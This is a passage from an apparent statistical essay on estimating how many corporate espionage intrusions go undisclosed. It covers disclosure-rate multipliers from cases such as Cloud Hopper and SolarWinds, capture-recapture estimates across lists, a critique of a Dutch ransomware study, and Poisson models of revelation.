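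Other names came out against the companies' wishes. The press identified Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman and Dow Chemical within days. Dark Reading's *More Victims Of Chinese Hacking Attacks Come Forward* (2010) reported that Northrop Grumman and Symantec would not confirm this. Morgan Stanley's intrusion surfaced in 2011, when hackers leaked emails from a security firm that worked for the bank. Goff's *Morgan Stanley hacked by China politburo?* (2011) reported that the emails showed the bank had closely guarded the details.

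Four of the 33 victims named themselves, which is 12% of the cohort and gives a multiplier of about eight. Adding the five that others exposed raises the public share to 27% and lowers the multiplier to under four. A researcher whose public list includes companies exposed by journalists and leaks needs the second multiplier, because the first would make the estimate more than twice as high as it should be. Yahoo may not belong among the five, since a person with knowledge of the matter said the company did not think it had suffered the same attack.

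### Cloud Hopper

Cloud Hopper was a Chinese campaign against managed service providers. After breaking into a provider, the hackers used passwords stolen from it to enter its clients' networks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* lists 14 victim companies by type of business, without naming them. It also mentions intrusions at more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, but those belong to an earlier campaign by the same group, so counting them would inflate this cohort.

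Reuters later identified eight compromised providers and more than a dozen of their clients (Carrier Management, 2019). A Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted in Fox Business' *Major US companies breached, robbed, and spied on by Chinese hackers*, raised the number of providers to at least twelve. With the clients Reuters identified, that makes at least 25 victims. The Journal also found hundreds of companies that had relationships with the breached providers. Those companies were exposed, but this does not prove that the hackers used the providers to reach them.

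Visma, a Norwegian software company, is the clearest example of a victim that disclosed voluntarily. It discussed its breach publicly in February 2019 to raise awareness in its industry, according to *China hacked Norway's Visma to steal client secrets* (Stubbs, 2019). Visma had a success to report, since it had caught the intruders early and was confident that they had not reached any client's network. Western governments had also blamed China for the campaign before Visma spoke.

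The travel booking company Sabre is harder to classify. It had disclosed an incident in 2015 involving servers run by an unnamed third party, and press reports at the time linked the hackers to the Chinese government. If Sabre is included, two of at least 25 victims disclosed, a share of at most 8%. Excluding it lowers that limit to 4%. The list of victims is also partly disputed. Reuters named the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls as a victim, but the company said it was confident that nobody had breached its data through its service providers.

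Service providers withheld information from hacked clients because they feared legal liability and bad publicity, according to the Reuters investigation reprinted in Business Today as *Inside the West's failed fight against China's 'Cloud Hopper' hackers*. The other companies' silence therefore does not show that they decided to conceal intrusions. Two former Hewlett Packard Enterprise employees said managers had cautioned against telling Sabre everything. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said that protecting its customers' data was always its top priority.

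Some victims may still not know that the hackers reached them. The 4% to 8% disclosure rate therefore reflects both the chance that a victim knows and its willingness to tell. If only half of the 25 knew, the disclosure rate among those that knew would be twice as high. The combined rate is useful for estimating a total, but it doesn't measure how secretive companies are.

### SolarWinds

In 2020 spies, probably Russian, hid a back door in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing computer networks. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the updates. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* puts the number hacked through the back door at fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the update, others put it on servers without internet access, and the spies ignored most of the rest. The White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 private companies as compromised,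 according to MeriTalk. Its figure may be higher because it covers the wider campaign, while SolarWinds counted only customers hacked through Orion.

The multiplier depends heavily on whether the disclosure rate is calculated from the 100 compromised companies or the 18,000 that downloaded the update. If 20 companies had named themselves, the rate would be 20% of the compromised companies, giving a multiplier of five. It would be only about 0.1% of those that downloaded the update, giving a multiplier of 900.

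There seems to be no complete tally of companies that came forward on their own. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Investigating Companies' Handling of SolarWinds Attack* (2021) reported that in June 2021 the SEC wrote to companies it believed the SolarWinds hack had affected. The SEC offered an amnesty to those that voluntarily described the effects, even if they should have told investors earlier. Skadden's *Recent SEC Enforcement Requests* (2021) notes that companies that had learned of the attack before September 2020 were not eligible. Any disclosure after the letters was prompted, so it is weak evidence of what companies do when nobody asks.

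The letters went to hundreds of companies, according to people quoted in techpartner.news' *Wide-ranging SolarWinds probe sparks fear in Corporate America*. That is more than the number of known victims, so the recipients are not a cohort either. The amnesty did not cover other breaches, so a company with another undisclosed breach had a reason to be careful. The SEC could have used the replies to count how many recipients the spies had compromised and how many of those had told investors, but it does not appear to have published such figures.

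The SEC's 2024 penalties provide limited information about four victims, Check Point, Unisys, Avaya and Mimecast. Infosecurity Magazine's *SEC Charges Tech Firms Over Misleading SolarWinds Hack Disclosures* describes the penalties, and Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* describes what the companies had disclosed.

| Company | Penalty | What it had told investors |
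|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described intrusions as a hypothetical risk, despite two that took gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | Disclosed access to a "limited number" of emails, but not to at least 145 files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Described the risk of intrusions in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Disclosed a breach but left out details |

Two of the four companies had disclosed a specific intrusion. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true disclosure rate runs from 7% to 93%. The SEC also chose these companies because it objected to their disclosures, so they cannot represent the other victims. Two commissioners dissented from the charges, and Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure* reports their view that the missing details were immaterial.

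Avaya's case shows why researchers have to decide in advance what counts as disclosure. The company disclosed that someone had read its email, but not that the intruder had also opened its files. A yes-or-no count would treat this partial disclosure the same as a full one.

### The 2025 campaign with about thirty targets

In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in only a small number of cases. Anthropic did not name the victims, so if one of them later announced a breach, outsiders might not be able to connect it with this campaign.

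Using all thirty targeted organisations as the denominator would count those that were never breached as victims that did not disclose. If the spies got into five organisations and one of them disclosed it, the disclosure rate would be 20% and the multiplier would be five. Dividing by thirty would give a rate of about 3% and a multiplier of 30, because the denominator would include 25 organisations that had no compromise to disclose.

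### Campaigns that nobody uncovered

Every cohort, including the telecom companies that Salt Typhoon entered, comes from a campaign that somebody discovered. An undiscovered campaign has no list of victims, and its disclosure rate is zero by definition, because any victim's disclosure would have revealed the campaign.

If 10% of the victims in discovered campaigns come forward, but those campaigns account for only half of all compromises, then only 5% of all victims come forward and the multiplier is 20 instead of 10. Cohorts can be used to estimate the disclosure rate within discovered campaigns, but not the share of all compromises those campaigns represent.

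Opinions vary on how many intrusions are missing from the public count, and some come from people with a commercial interest. After the security firm McAfee uncovered a campaign against more than 70 organisations in 2011, its vice president Dmitri Alperovitch was convinced that the great majority of victims rarely discover an intrusion. This view, quoted by NDTV, is not a measurement.

A cohort's list of victims may also be incomplete. The missing victims are more likely to be those that did not disclose, which makes the observed disclosure rate too high. Wrongly including companies that fought off the attack makes the rate too low. The two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal.

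The victims of a campaign also do not decide independently whether to disclose, because they receive the same warnings, read the same headlines and watch what the others do. If the 33 companies in the Google campaign had decided independently, the four disclosures would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 28% for the disclosure rate, or a multiplier of between about four and 29. The real uncertainty is wider, because one well-publicised campaign is closer to a single observation than to 33.

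### How an uncertain rate inflates the average total

Uncertainty about the disclosure rate widens the range of possible totals and raises their average above the total implied by the average rate. This is because a low rate increases the total by more than an equally likely high rate reduces it. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. The average rate of 20% gives a multiplier of five, but the two possible multipliers are ten and 3.3, which average 6.7.

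Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). If all rates seem equally likely at first, and one of eight victims then turns out to have disclosed, the result is Beta(2, 8). For a rate *p* with a beta distribution,

average of *p* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

average of 1/*p* = (*a* + *b* − 1) ÷ (*a* − 1), provided *a* is greater than one

With Beta(2, 8), the average disclosure rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, but the average multiplier is 9 ÷ 1, or 9. Dividing six public cases by the average rate gives an estimate of 30 compromises, while multiplying them by the average multiplier gives 54. The next table keeps the average rate at 20% and changes only the amount of evidence.

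| Evidence | Distribution | Average rate | Average multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 98 victims disclosed | Beta(20, 80) | 20% | 5.2 |
| 1 of 8 disclosed | Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 9 |
| 0 of 3 disclosed | Beta(1, 4) | 20% | Infinite |

The average in the last row is infinite because, with so little evidence, disclosure rates extremely close to zero remain plausible enough to dominate it. The median is more useful here, at about 6.3 for Beta(1, 4) and 5.6 for Beta(2, 8).

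Under Beta(2, 8), the multiplier has a 95% chance of lying between about 2 and 36. Six public cases could then represent from about 12 to more than 200 compromises. Reporting only the estimate of 30 or only the estimate of 54 leaves out most of this range.

The estimated total becomes more sensitive to error as the disclosure rate falls. If the dark rate is above 99%, as one Swiss estimate suggests, the multiplier is above 100, and an error of half a percentage point can double the total. A cohort of a few dozen victims is too small to estimate the rate that precisely.

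### When the public count is zero

If no case is public, the estimate is zero whatever the multiplier. With a multiplier of 33, one public case would raise the estimate to 33. The method is therefore least informative for small groups of companies, such as AI developers, where a public count of zero or one is quite likely.

A count of zero can still set an upper limit if the rate is known. When *N* compromises each have an independent chance *p* of becoming public, the chance that none does is

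(1 − *p*)^*N*

If each compromise has a 3% chance of becoming public, 20 compromises would produce no public case 54% of the time. Even 98 would produce none about 5% of the time, so a public count of zero would not rule out several dozen compromises. If the chance were 20%, about 13 compromises would be enough to reduce the probability of a zero count to about 5%.

These limits are too low if victims tend to become public together. Suppose the 98 compromises belonged to ten campaigns, each of which had a 3% chance of becoming public as a whole and otherwise stayed hidden. The chance of seeing no public case would then be 74%, not 5%.

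## Estimating missing victims from the overlap between lists

Capture–recapture estimates the missing cases from the overlap between lists, so unlike a multiplier, it doesn't require a disclosure rate measured in another group of victims. For two independent lists of a given size, the fewer companies they have in common, the more victims are likely to be missing from both.

The method comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then checks how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. For people or companies, statisticians compare lists, and often call the method multiple systems estimation. Quetelet recommended an early version for censuses, a few years before he resorted to a fixed ratio of known to unknown crimes. Binette and Steorts (2021) recount in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that he dropped the census method after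 a critic questioned its assumptions. Statisticians still argue about those assumptions.

### Two lists

Suppose a government agency knows of 40 companies that spies compromised last year, a security firm knows of 30, and six companies are on both lists. The agency therefore knows of six of the firm's 30 cases, or 20%. If the firm's cases are typical, the agency also knows of 20% of all compromises, so its 40 cases are a fifth of the total, which must be 200. In general,

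estimated total = size of list A × size of list B ÷ number on both lists

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator. The two lists name 64 different companies (40 + 30 − 6), which leaves 136 on neither.

When few names overlap, the formula tends to overshoot, and with no overlap it fails altogether. Chapman's correction for small samples adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end:

estimated total = (A + 1) × (B + 1) ÷ (number on both + 1) − 1

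The table keeps the lists at 40 and 30 names and changes only the overlap.

| Names on both lists | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80 | 78 |
| 6 | 200 | 181 |
| 2 | 600 | 423 |
| 0 | Infinite | 1,270 |

Chapman's figure in the last row is finite only because of the added ones, so it says little about how many victims there are.

### What the formula assumes

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French hospital study that used two lists of patients, sets out the usual conditions. One is that the population must be closed, meaning that both lists draw on the same fixed set of cases from the same place and period. This condition is hard to meet for espionage because intrusions take so long to discover. If the agency dates a case by the break-in and the firm dates it by the clean-up a year later, their lists for any one year will share few names, and the estimated total will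 be too high.

Researchers must also match the names correctly. In the example, failing to recognise three of the six shared companies would double the estimate to 400. Such errors are a serious risk when sources hide victims' identities. The US indictment over Cloud Hopper named none of its victims, so nobody could reliably match them to a security firm's clients.

The other two conditions are that the lists are independent and that every victim has the same chance of being listed. Bhuyan and Chatterjee (2022), in *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data*, distinguish the two ways these conditions fail. One is that inclusion on one list may affect inclusion on another, as when a security firm reports its cases to the agency. Böhning and van der Heijden (2015) note that both formulas then underestimate the total, because being on one list makes a victim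 more likely to be on the other.

The estimate can also be too low if some victims are more likely than others to be listed, even if nobody passes on a name. Suppose spies compromise 100 large and 100 small companies, and each of two lists independently includes 40% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. Each list then has 50 names, and they share 17 (16 large companies and one small). The formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 victims, but the actual number is 200.

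Calculating each group separately gives the right answer, 100 in each. But researchers can do this only if they can tell the groups apart, and here the estimate for small companies depends on a single name that appears on both lists.

Both problems usually produce positive dependence, where a victim on one list is more likely to be on the other. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Negative dependence, where a victim on one list is less likely to be on the other, makes the estimate too high.

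### Ransomware in the Netherlands

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to extortion rather than espionage. It combined three lists of ransomware attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022: 434 police reports, 69 cases from a leading incident-response firm, which helps victims recover, and 61 entries from leak sites, where attackers expose victims who refuse to pay. Matching the lists by company name, size and date left 477 distinct attacks.

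| Where the attack appeared | Large companies | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police only | 30 | 48 | 293 |
| Response firm only | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Leak sites only | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Police and response firm | 8 | 13 | 4 |
| Police and leak sites | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Response firm and leak sites | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Total known | 57 | 88 | 332 |

The rows add up to 426 police reports, 55 response cases and 63 leak-site entries. These counts differ slightly from those in the paper's text, but the total of 477 is the same.

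Large companies, those with more than 250 employees, allow three separate two-list estimates.

| Pair of lists | Sizes | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and leak sites | 48 and 19 | 10 | 91 |
| Response firm and leak sites | 11 and 19 | 3 | 70 |
| Police and response firm | 48 and 11 | 10 | 53 |

The last estimate is impossibly low, since 57 attacks are already known. It is so low because ten of the response firm's eleven clients had also gone to the police, so the two lists are clearly not independent. The firm may have advised its clients to report, their insurers may have required it, or the companies that hire experts may also be the ones that call the police.

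### Models for three lists

With three lists, researchers can allow for some dependence. They usually fit a log-linear model, which writes the logarithm of the expected number of cases in each row of the table as a sum of terms. There is one term for the overall level, one for each list, and one for each pair of lists that tend to share cases. For lists A, B and C, the expected number on A and B but not C is

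log(expected number) = level + A + B + AB

The formula for the expected number of victims on no list contains only the first term, the level, so estimating the level also gives an estimate of the number of hidden victims.

A complete model would need an eighth term for all three lists together, but the table has only seven rows for each size of company. Researchers therefore set the eighth term to zero. This amounts to assuming that the link between any two lists is equally strong among cases on the third list and cases missing from it. No data can test that assumption, because half of the comparison involves cases that nobody has seen. If the model keeps every link between pairs, the answer is

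hidden cases = (all three × A only × B only × C only) ÷ (A and B × A and C × B and C)

where each pair in the second bracket excludes cases on the third list. For large companies, the formula gives 2 × 30 × 0 × 8 ÷ (8 × 8 × 1), which is zero hidden attacks. For medium companies it divides by zero and gives infinity, and for small ones it gives about 33,000. With so few shared cases, the most flexible model is useless.

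Meurs and colleagues therefore analysed all three company sizes together and looked for a simpler model. Their chosen model includes a link between the police and the response firm, and a link between the response firm and the leak sites that varies with company size. It assumes no direct link between police reports and leak sites. They estimated 81 hidden attacks on large companies in addition to the 57 known, for a total of 138. They considered the results for large and medium companies reliable, but called their estimate of about 2,700 attacks on small companies unreliable.

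When Meurs and colleagues added a direct link between police reports and leak sites to their model, their estimate of missing attacks on large companies rose from 81 to 169, or 226 including the known attacks. Two standard criteria for weighing a model's fit against its complexity gave conflicting results on whether to add the link. The team left it out, partly because the estimate returned to 81 when they refitted the larger model without the small companies.

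### The known attacks were counted twice

The 138 appears to include the 57 known attacks twice. Another model in the same paper makes this easy to check. It treats police reports as independent of the other two lists, which turns the problem back into a two-list one. The police had 48 large companies, the other lists together had 27, and 18 were on both sides:

48 × 27 ÷ 18 = 72

For this model, Meurs and colleagues list 72 attacks on large companies, which is the total of 57 known attacks and 15 hidden ones. The same calculation also reproduces their figures of 111 for medium companies and 1,182 for small ones. The 72 appears in the same column as the 81 that they treat as hidden attacks under their chosen model. Fitting that model to the published counts gives about 24 hidden attacks on large companies, and adding the 57 known attacks gives 81, which suggests that the 81 is also a total.

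| Model for large companies | Total with known attacks added again | Corrected total | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police independent of the other lists | 129 | 72 | 15 |
| Chosen model | 138 | 81 | 24 |
| Chosen model plus link between police and leak sites | 226 | 169 | 112 |

The correction changes the study's main finding. Under the chosen model, the dark rate for large companies, meaning the share of attacks on none of the three lists, falls from 59% to 30%. But the estimate now depends even more on the choice of model, because adding one link raises the number of hidden attacks almost fivefold.

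The paper's abstract also wrongly states that victims reported 41.4% of attacks on large companies to the police. That figure is the share of attacks that appear on at least one of the three lists, 57 out of a published total of 138. The police list had 48 attacks, which is 35% of the published total or 59% of the corrected one.

Meurs and colleagues also compared their results with a national survey, in which 4.0% of large companies reported a ransomware attack in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022. They reported that these rates agreed with their own interval of 2.1% to 4.7%, but the survey rates are annual and the interval covers four years. Divided by four, the interval is 0.5% to 1.2% a year, and the corrected estimate is about 0.8% a year, a quarter of the survey's average.

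The survey does not confirm the estimate. Its figure may be too high for this purpose, since Meurs and colleagues suggest that it could include attempted attacks and companies that suffered only because a supplier was hit. The three lists may also have missed many attacks, which positive dependence would cause.

### Chao's lower bound

Another approach sets a minimum without modelling each link. If most known cases appear on only one list, many more are probably on none. The formula in *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) is

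minimum total = known cases + *f*₁² ÷ (2 × *f*₂)

where *f*₁ is the number of cases on exactly one list and *f*₂ the number on exactly two. With only three lists, the added term shrinks by a third. In the Dutch data for large companies, *f*₁ is 38 and *f*₂ is 17, so the minimum is 57 + ⅔ × 42.5, or about 85.

The minimum of 85 is above the corrected 81 from the chosen model, so at least one of the two must be wrong. *Multiple Systems Estimation*, a guide from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, explains that Chao's method allows for victims with unequal chances of being listed but not for lists that influence each other. The minimum can also fail when one list is much longer than the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 victims, and three independent lists catch 50%, 10% and 10% of them. On average, 495 victims appear on one list and 95 on two, which gives a minimum of 1,455. The Dutch police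 list was more than four times as long as the response firm's, so 85 may not be a true minimum.

### The dispute over modern slavery

The choice of model was also central to an argument about the number of people in modern slavery in Britain. In 2014 the government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims. Police, charities and other bodies had recorded 2,744 people, of whom only 221 were on more than one list.

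*On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed the same data. The original procedure started by treating the lists as independent, then added links between pairs when they were statistically significant. It gave a total of 11,313, with a 95% confidence interval of 9,889 to 13,063. The reanalysis started with every link between two or three lists, then removed those that contributed least. It gave a total of 5,552, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485. Both ways of choosing a model are standard, but the two intervals do not overlap.

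In 10,000 simulated sets of lists for a population of known size, the original procedure's 95% intervals contained the true number only 39% of the time. The intervals were too narrow because the procedure treated links dropped during the search for a model as if they were known to be absent. Keeping every link between pairs of lists raised that figure to 94%, but on the real data it widened the interval to between about 6,000 and 21,000.

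Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Two of them, Maarten Cruyff and Peter van der Heijden, later worked on the Dutch ransomware study. According to the critics' reply, *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020), the defenders said that richer countries had no reliable method before this one, and that the criticism would disqualify statistical modelling as a whole. They also thought the simulation should have left out the links that the original analysis had found insignificant.

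Whitehead and colleagues answered that a method should work whichever links exist. They accepted that newer intervals, which allow for the search, were more promising. For the British data, one such interval runs from 9,300 to 14,300. But they saw no justification for assuming there are no links among three lists, and said they had never found an explanation of that assumption that a non-statistician could judge.

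The critics seem to have the stronger argument. The defenders are right that all statistics requires models, but here the untestable part of the model determines most of the answer. Silverman, who produced the government's estimate, partly concedes this in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019). He found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers and that other fitting methods might choose one of them. His newer method gives more stable results, but a stable estimate can still be wrong if it relies on the same assumption every time. In March 2020 Britain's Office for National Statistics recommended against repeating the 2014 method, citing the statistical model as well as changes in the data.

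Other tests have gone better. Binette and Steorts treated one list at a time as the whole population and estimated its known length from the other lists. Across ten such tests on slavery data, the median estimate was between 14% and 39% too low, depending on the method. The best method's 95% intervals contained the true length nine times in ten. These tests are easier than the real task, though, because everyone on a list is someone an organisation could find.

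HRDAG cites its own 2002 study of Kosovo, which used about 4,400 documented deaths to estimate that 10,356 Kosovar Albanian civilians had died between March and June 1999. A later attempt to record every death and disappearance in 1998 and 1999 found about 14,000, most of them in those four months. The later count includes some soldiers, so the match is not exact, but it supports an estimate that critics had called implausible. Espionage victims are harder to count because a company may never learn that someone copied its files, whereas families know when a relative is missing.

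### Lists of espionage victims

Companies that spies have compromised could appear on at least four kinds of list: governments' records of the companies they have warned, security vendors' records of their clients' cases, companies' own public disclosures, and journalists' reports that name victims. The table gives the likely links between each pair of lists.

| Pair of lists | Why they depend on each other | Probable error in the total |
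|---|---|---|
| Government warnings, vendor cases | A warned company hires a vendor, or the vendor alerts the government | Too low |
| Government warnings, company disclosures | A warning gives the company something to disclose, but both sides may prefer secrecy | Uncertain |
| Government warnings, press reports | Officials announce or leak some cases and classify others | Uncertain |
| Vendor cases, company disclosures | An investigation supplies the facts for a notice, but lawyers may restrict their use | Uncertain |
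| Vendor cases, press reports | Vendors publicise their research but protect clients' names | Uncertain |
| Company disclosures, press reports | Journalists report the notices, and exposure forces companies to admit intrusions | Too low |

Researchers can't correct for the bias in the uncertain pairs because they don't know its direction. In the earlier example, with 200 actual compromises and lists of 40 and 30, an overlap of 15 would give an estimate of 80, and an overlap of two would give 600. The overlap could be 15 if the vendor passes some of its cases to the government, or two if the vendor's clients distrust the government.

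Referrals between lists are especially troublesome. Suppose the FBI warns ten companies, each hires the same vendor, and a reporter obtains all ten names from the vendor. All ten companies are then on all three lists, and the estimated total is ten, however many other victims there are, because one discovery has been counted as three separate ones. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call such cases "precaptured" in *Recapture or Precapture?* and show that direct referrals will often violate the assumption behind log-linear models, so adding a third list does not necessarily solve the problem.

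The size of the error also depends on how many victims are hidden. Binette and Steorts show that, for large populations,

relative error = share of victims on no list × (*e*^γ − 1)

where γ (gamma) measures the link that the model wrongly assumes to be zero. With two lists, if being on one doubles the odds of being on the other, *e*^γ is 0.5. The estimate is then 15% too low when 30% of victims are on no list, and 45% too low when 90% are. The same flaw in the lists therefore does three times as much damage in the second case, which is probably closer to espionage.

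Adding more lists may not help much. In one example, about three-quarters of victims are on no list, and victims differ moderately in their chances of being listed. An estimate from three lists is then about half the true total, and an estimate from six is barely better.

The overlap between public databases is a poor basis for estimating missing victims, because their compilers read the same news and technical reports. EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* has 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024, and other projects track operations by states. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, one team consulted other datasets while building its own dataset of state operations. Two such databases would overlap heavily even if both missed most espionage. These databases also count incidents or operations, and a single one may have dozens of victims.

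A researcher could instead take one database and sort its sources into government, vendor, company and press. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) similarly sorted the sources in a United Nations record of migrant deaths into four groups. The record listed 1,562 deadly incidents, and they estimated that between 2,170 and 2,952 had taken place. They warn that all the information passed through one team, which may not have noted every source for an incident it already knew about. The estimate therefore covers only what that team's record missed. They also found that incidents with fewer deaths were less likely to enter the record. Small thefts from small companies could be missing from an espionage database for a similar reason.

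When nobody can justify an assumption of independence, a range is more honest than a single figure. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) shows how to derive one from weaker assumptions about how the lists depend on each other. For two lists, let the odds ratio be the factor by which being on one list multiplies the odds of being on the other. Then

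hidden cases = odds ratio × (A only × B only ÷ both)

With lists of 40 and 30 and an overlap of six, 34 companies are only on the first list and 24 only on the second. An odds ratio of one gives 136 companies on neither list and the original total of 200. If experts agree that the ratio is between one and four, the total lies between 200 and 608, before allowing for chance. If they know only that it is at least one, 200 is the minimum and there is no upper limit. For espionage, such a minimum might be the most useful result, but only for pairs of lists whose dependence is clearly positive.

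### Two vendors following the same spies

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on how far vendors' knowledge overlaps. It compares indicators from two leading sellers of threat intelligence, which is information that helps customers defend themselves against attackers. Indicators include internet addresses, domain names and digital fingerprints of hostile files. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track between 2013 and 2018, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators came from both, depending on the type.

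In a separate comparison of feeds from late 2018, 13% of one vendor's indicators also appeared in the other vendor's feed. Lincoln–Petersen would then put the total number of indicators at nearly eight times the number in the second feed (1 ÷ 0.13 = 7.7).

That result estimates the number of indicators, not victims. One intrusion can leave dozens of indicators, and two vendors investigating the same company might publish different ones, so vendors with a low overlap could have many victims in common or hardly any. The result is doubtful even as a count of indicators, because vendors with customers in different industries or regions would have negatively dependent lists, which inflate the total. A comparison over a short period would also miss some matches, because when an indicator did appear in both feeds, the second vendor was on average about a month behind the first.

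Bouwman and colleagues show that one vendor's reports are a poor guide to the full activity of a group of attackers. To estimate the number of victims, vendors would have to compare the names of their clients, which they normally keep confidential. A trusted agency could match the names and publish only the totals, but it would still have to find out how each client got on each list.

### Victims with no chance of being listed

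All these methods assume that every victim could have appeared on at least one of the lists, but some victims of espionage could not have. If spies use a technique that no agency or vendor can recognise, and the victim notices nothing, the intrusion will not appear on any list, however many lists researchers combine.

In the invented example, nobody detected 100 of the 200 compromises. Suppose those 100 could not have appeared on any list, and several independent lists each covered the other 100 well. Capture–recapture would estimate 100 compromises, which is correct for those that could be listed but only half the total. The lists would be the same whether there were zero undetectable intrusions or 10,000, so a larger sample would only make the estimate of 100 more precise.

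Better sources can make this group smaller. A government that watches the spies' servers may identify victims that have noticed nothing, which gives those victims a chance of being listed. But they will seldom be on a second list, unless the government's warning leads to their being listed there.

When victims' chances of being listed vary widely, Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose estimating only the number whose chance exceeds some threshold. In their simulations, this gave smaller errors than trying to estimate everyone, even when they judged the result against the full total. Applied to espionage, the method would estimate the number of compromises that agencies, vendors or journalists have a reasonable chance of finding. That estimate would stay the same even if a spy service whose methods nobody had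 learned to recognise doubled its intrusions.

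## Separating how often intrusions happen from how often they are revealed

The public count depends on how often spies get in and how often their intrusions become public, both of which are unknown. Collecting more public cases cannot separate the two, so multipliers and overlapping lists rely on information from outside the count.

Let λ (lambda) be the average number of intrusions per firm-year, meaning one company observed for one year. Let π be the revelation probability and *E* the number of firm-years. If intrusions happen independently and at a steady rate, their total follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how counts of rare events vary, with mean λ*E*. Each intrusion then either becomes public or stays hidden, a process that statisticians call thinning. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026), which models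 recorded sightings in ecology, states the general rule. If each event in a Poisson process survives independently with probability *p*, the survivors form another Poisson process with *p* times the original rate. The public count is therefore also Poisson, with

mean = λ × π × *E*

Public counts identify the product λπ, meaning that enough data would settle its value, but they do not identify λ and π separately. The table shows three possibilities for 1,000 firm-years.

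| Intrusions per firm-year (λ) | Revelation probability (π) | Expected public | Expected hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 2 | 198 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 2 | 18 |
| 0.004 | 50% | 2 | 2 |

The probability of any given public count is the same in all three rows, so even a century of such counts would not help anyone choose between them.

### From two disclosures to six

Suppose public cases rise from two to six in the year after a new disclosure law. Intrusions may have tripled, or each intrusion may have become three times as likely to be revealed. Intrusions may also have risen by half while the chance of each being revealed doubled. Neither may have changed, since if each of the eight cases were equally likely to fall in either year, six or more would fall in the second year 14% of the time.

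A probability cannot exceed one, so if the probability of revelation tripled while the frequency of intrusions stayed the same, that probability was at most one third before the law. This rules out the last row of the table but not the other two.

Recorded breaches have jumped after reporting laws took effect. Kesan and Zhang, cited in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors*, noted that recorded US breaches grew substantially once states began to require notification. In Australia, notifications rose by 712% in the first year of compulsory reporting, according to *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2025). This eightfold rise almost certainly came mainly from the change in reporting. But that conclusion relies on an assumption from outside the data, that attacks do not multiply by eight in a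 year. A rise from two recorded intrusions to six is much easier to explain by a real increase in spying.

Avanzi and colleagues instead assume that the revelation probability, π, stays constant, so that if the count doubles, breaches have doubled too. To make this plausible, they analysed breach notices from eight US states separately, and only from the period after notifying the attorney general became compulsory. They found that breaches were fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards. They accept that other changes, such as heavier penalties, could still have affected reporting. Even if the assumption holds, the counts show only the trend in breaches and not their total number, because π could have been constant at 5% or at 50%.

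### What the public count adds once the rates are known

If a researcher somehow knew both λ and π, the public count would provide no further information about the hidden count. To see why, let *A* be the expected number of public cases (πλ*E*) and *B* the expected number of hidden ones ((1 − π)λ*E*). The probability of *x* public and *u* hidden cases is the Poisson probability of *x* + *u* intrusions, multiplied by the chance that exactly *x* of them become public. The terms rearrange into

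[*e*^(−*A*) × *A*^*x* ÷ *x*!] × [*e*^(−*B*) × *B*^*u* ÷ *u*!]

The first bracket contains only the public count and the second contains only the hidden count, so the two counts vary independently. Bradshaw and Blei (2024) derive the same result in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*.

With 2,000 firm-years, λ of 0.1 and π of 3%, we would expect 200 intrusions, six public and 194 hidden. The expected hidden number is still 194 whether the year brings no public cases or 12. Multiplying the public count by 33 would give totals of zero and about 400. Using this multiplier means treating a high public count as evidence of more intrusions, which makes sense only while λ is uncertain.

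The independence no longer holds when cases come to light together. If a software supplier discloses a breach, that is evidence of hidden intrusions at its customers. Intrusions that lead to further intrusions cause another problem, which *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) demonstrates with simulated counts. Each period's expected count was five plus 0.8 times the previous count, and 40% of events were recorded. Dividing the recorded counts by 0.4 did not recover either the five or the 0.8, because random omissions obscure the link between one period and the next. So even a correct multiplier could mislead analysts about how spies move from one company to another.

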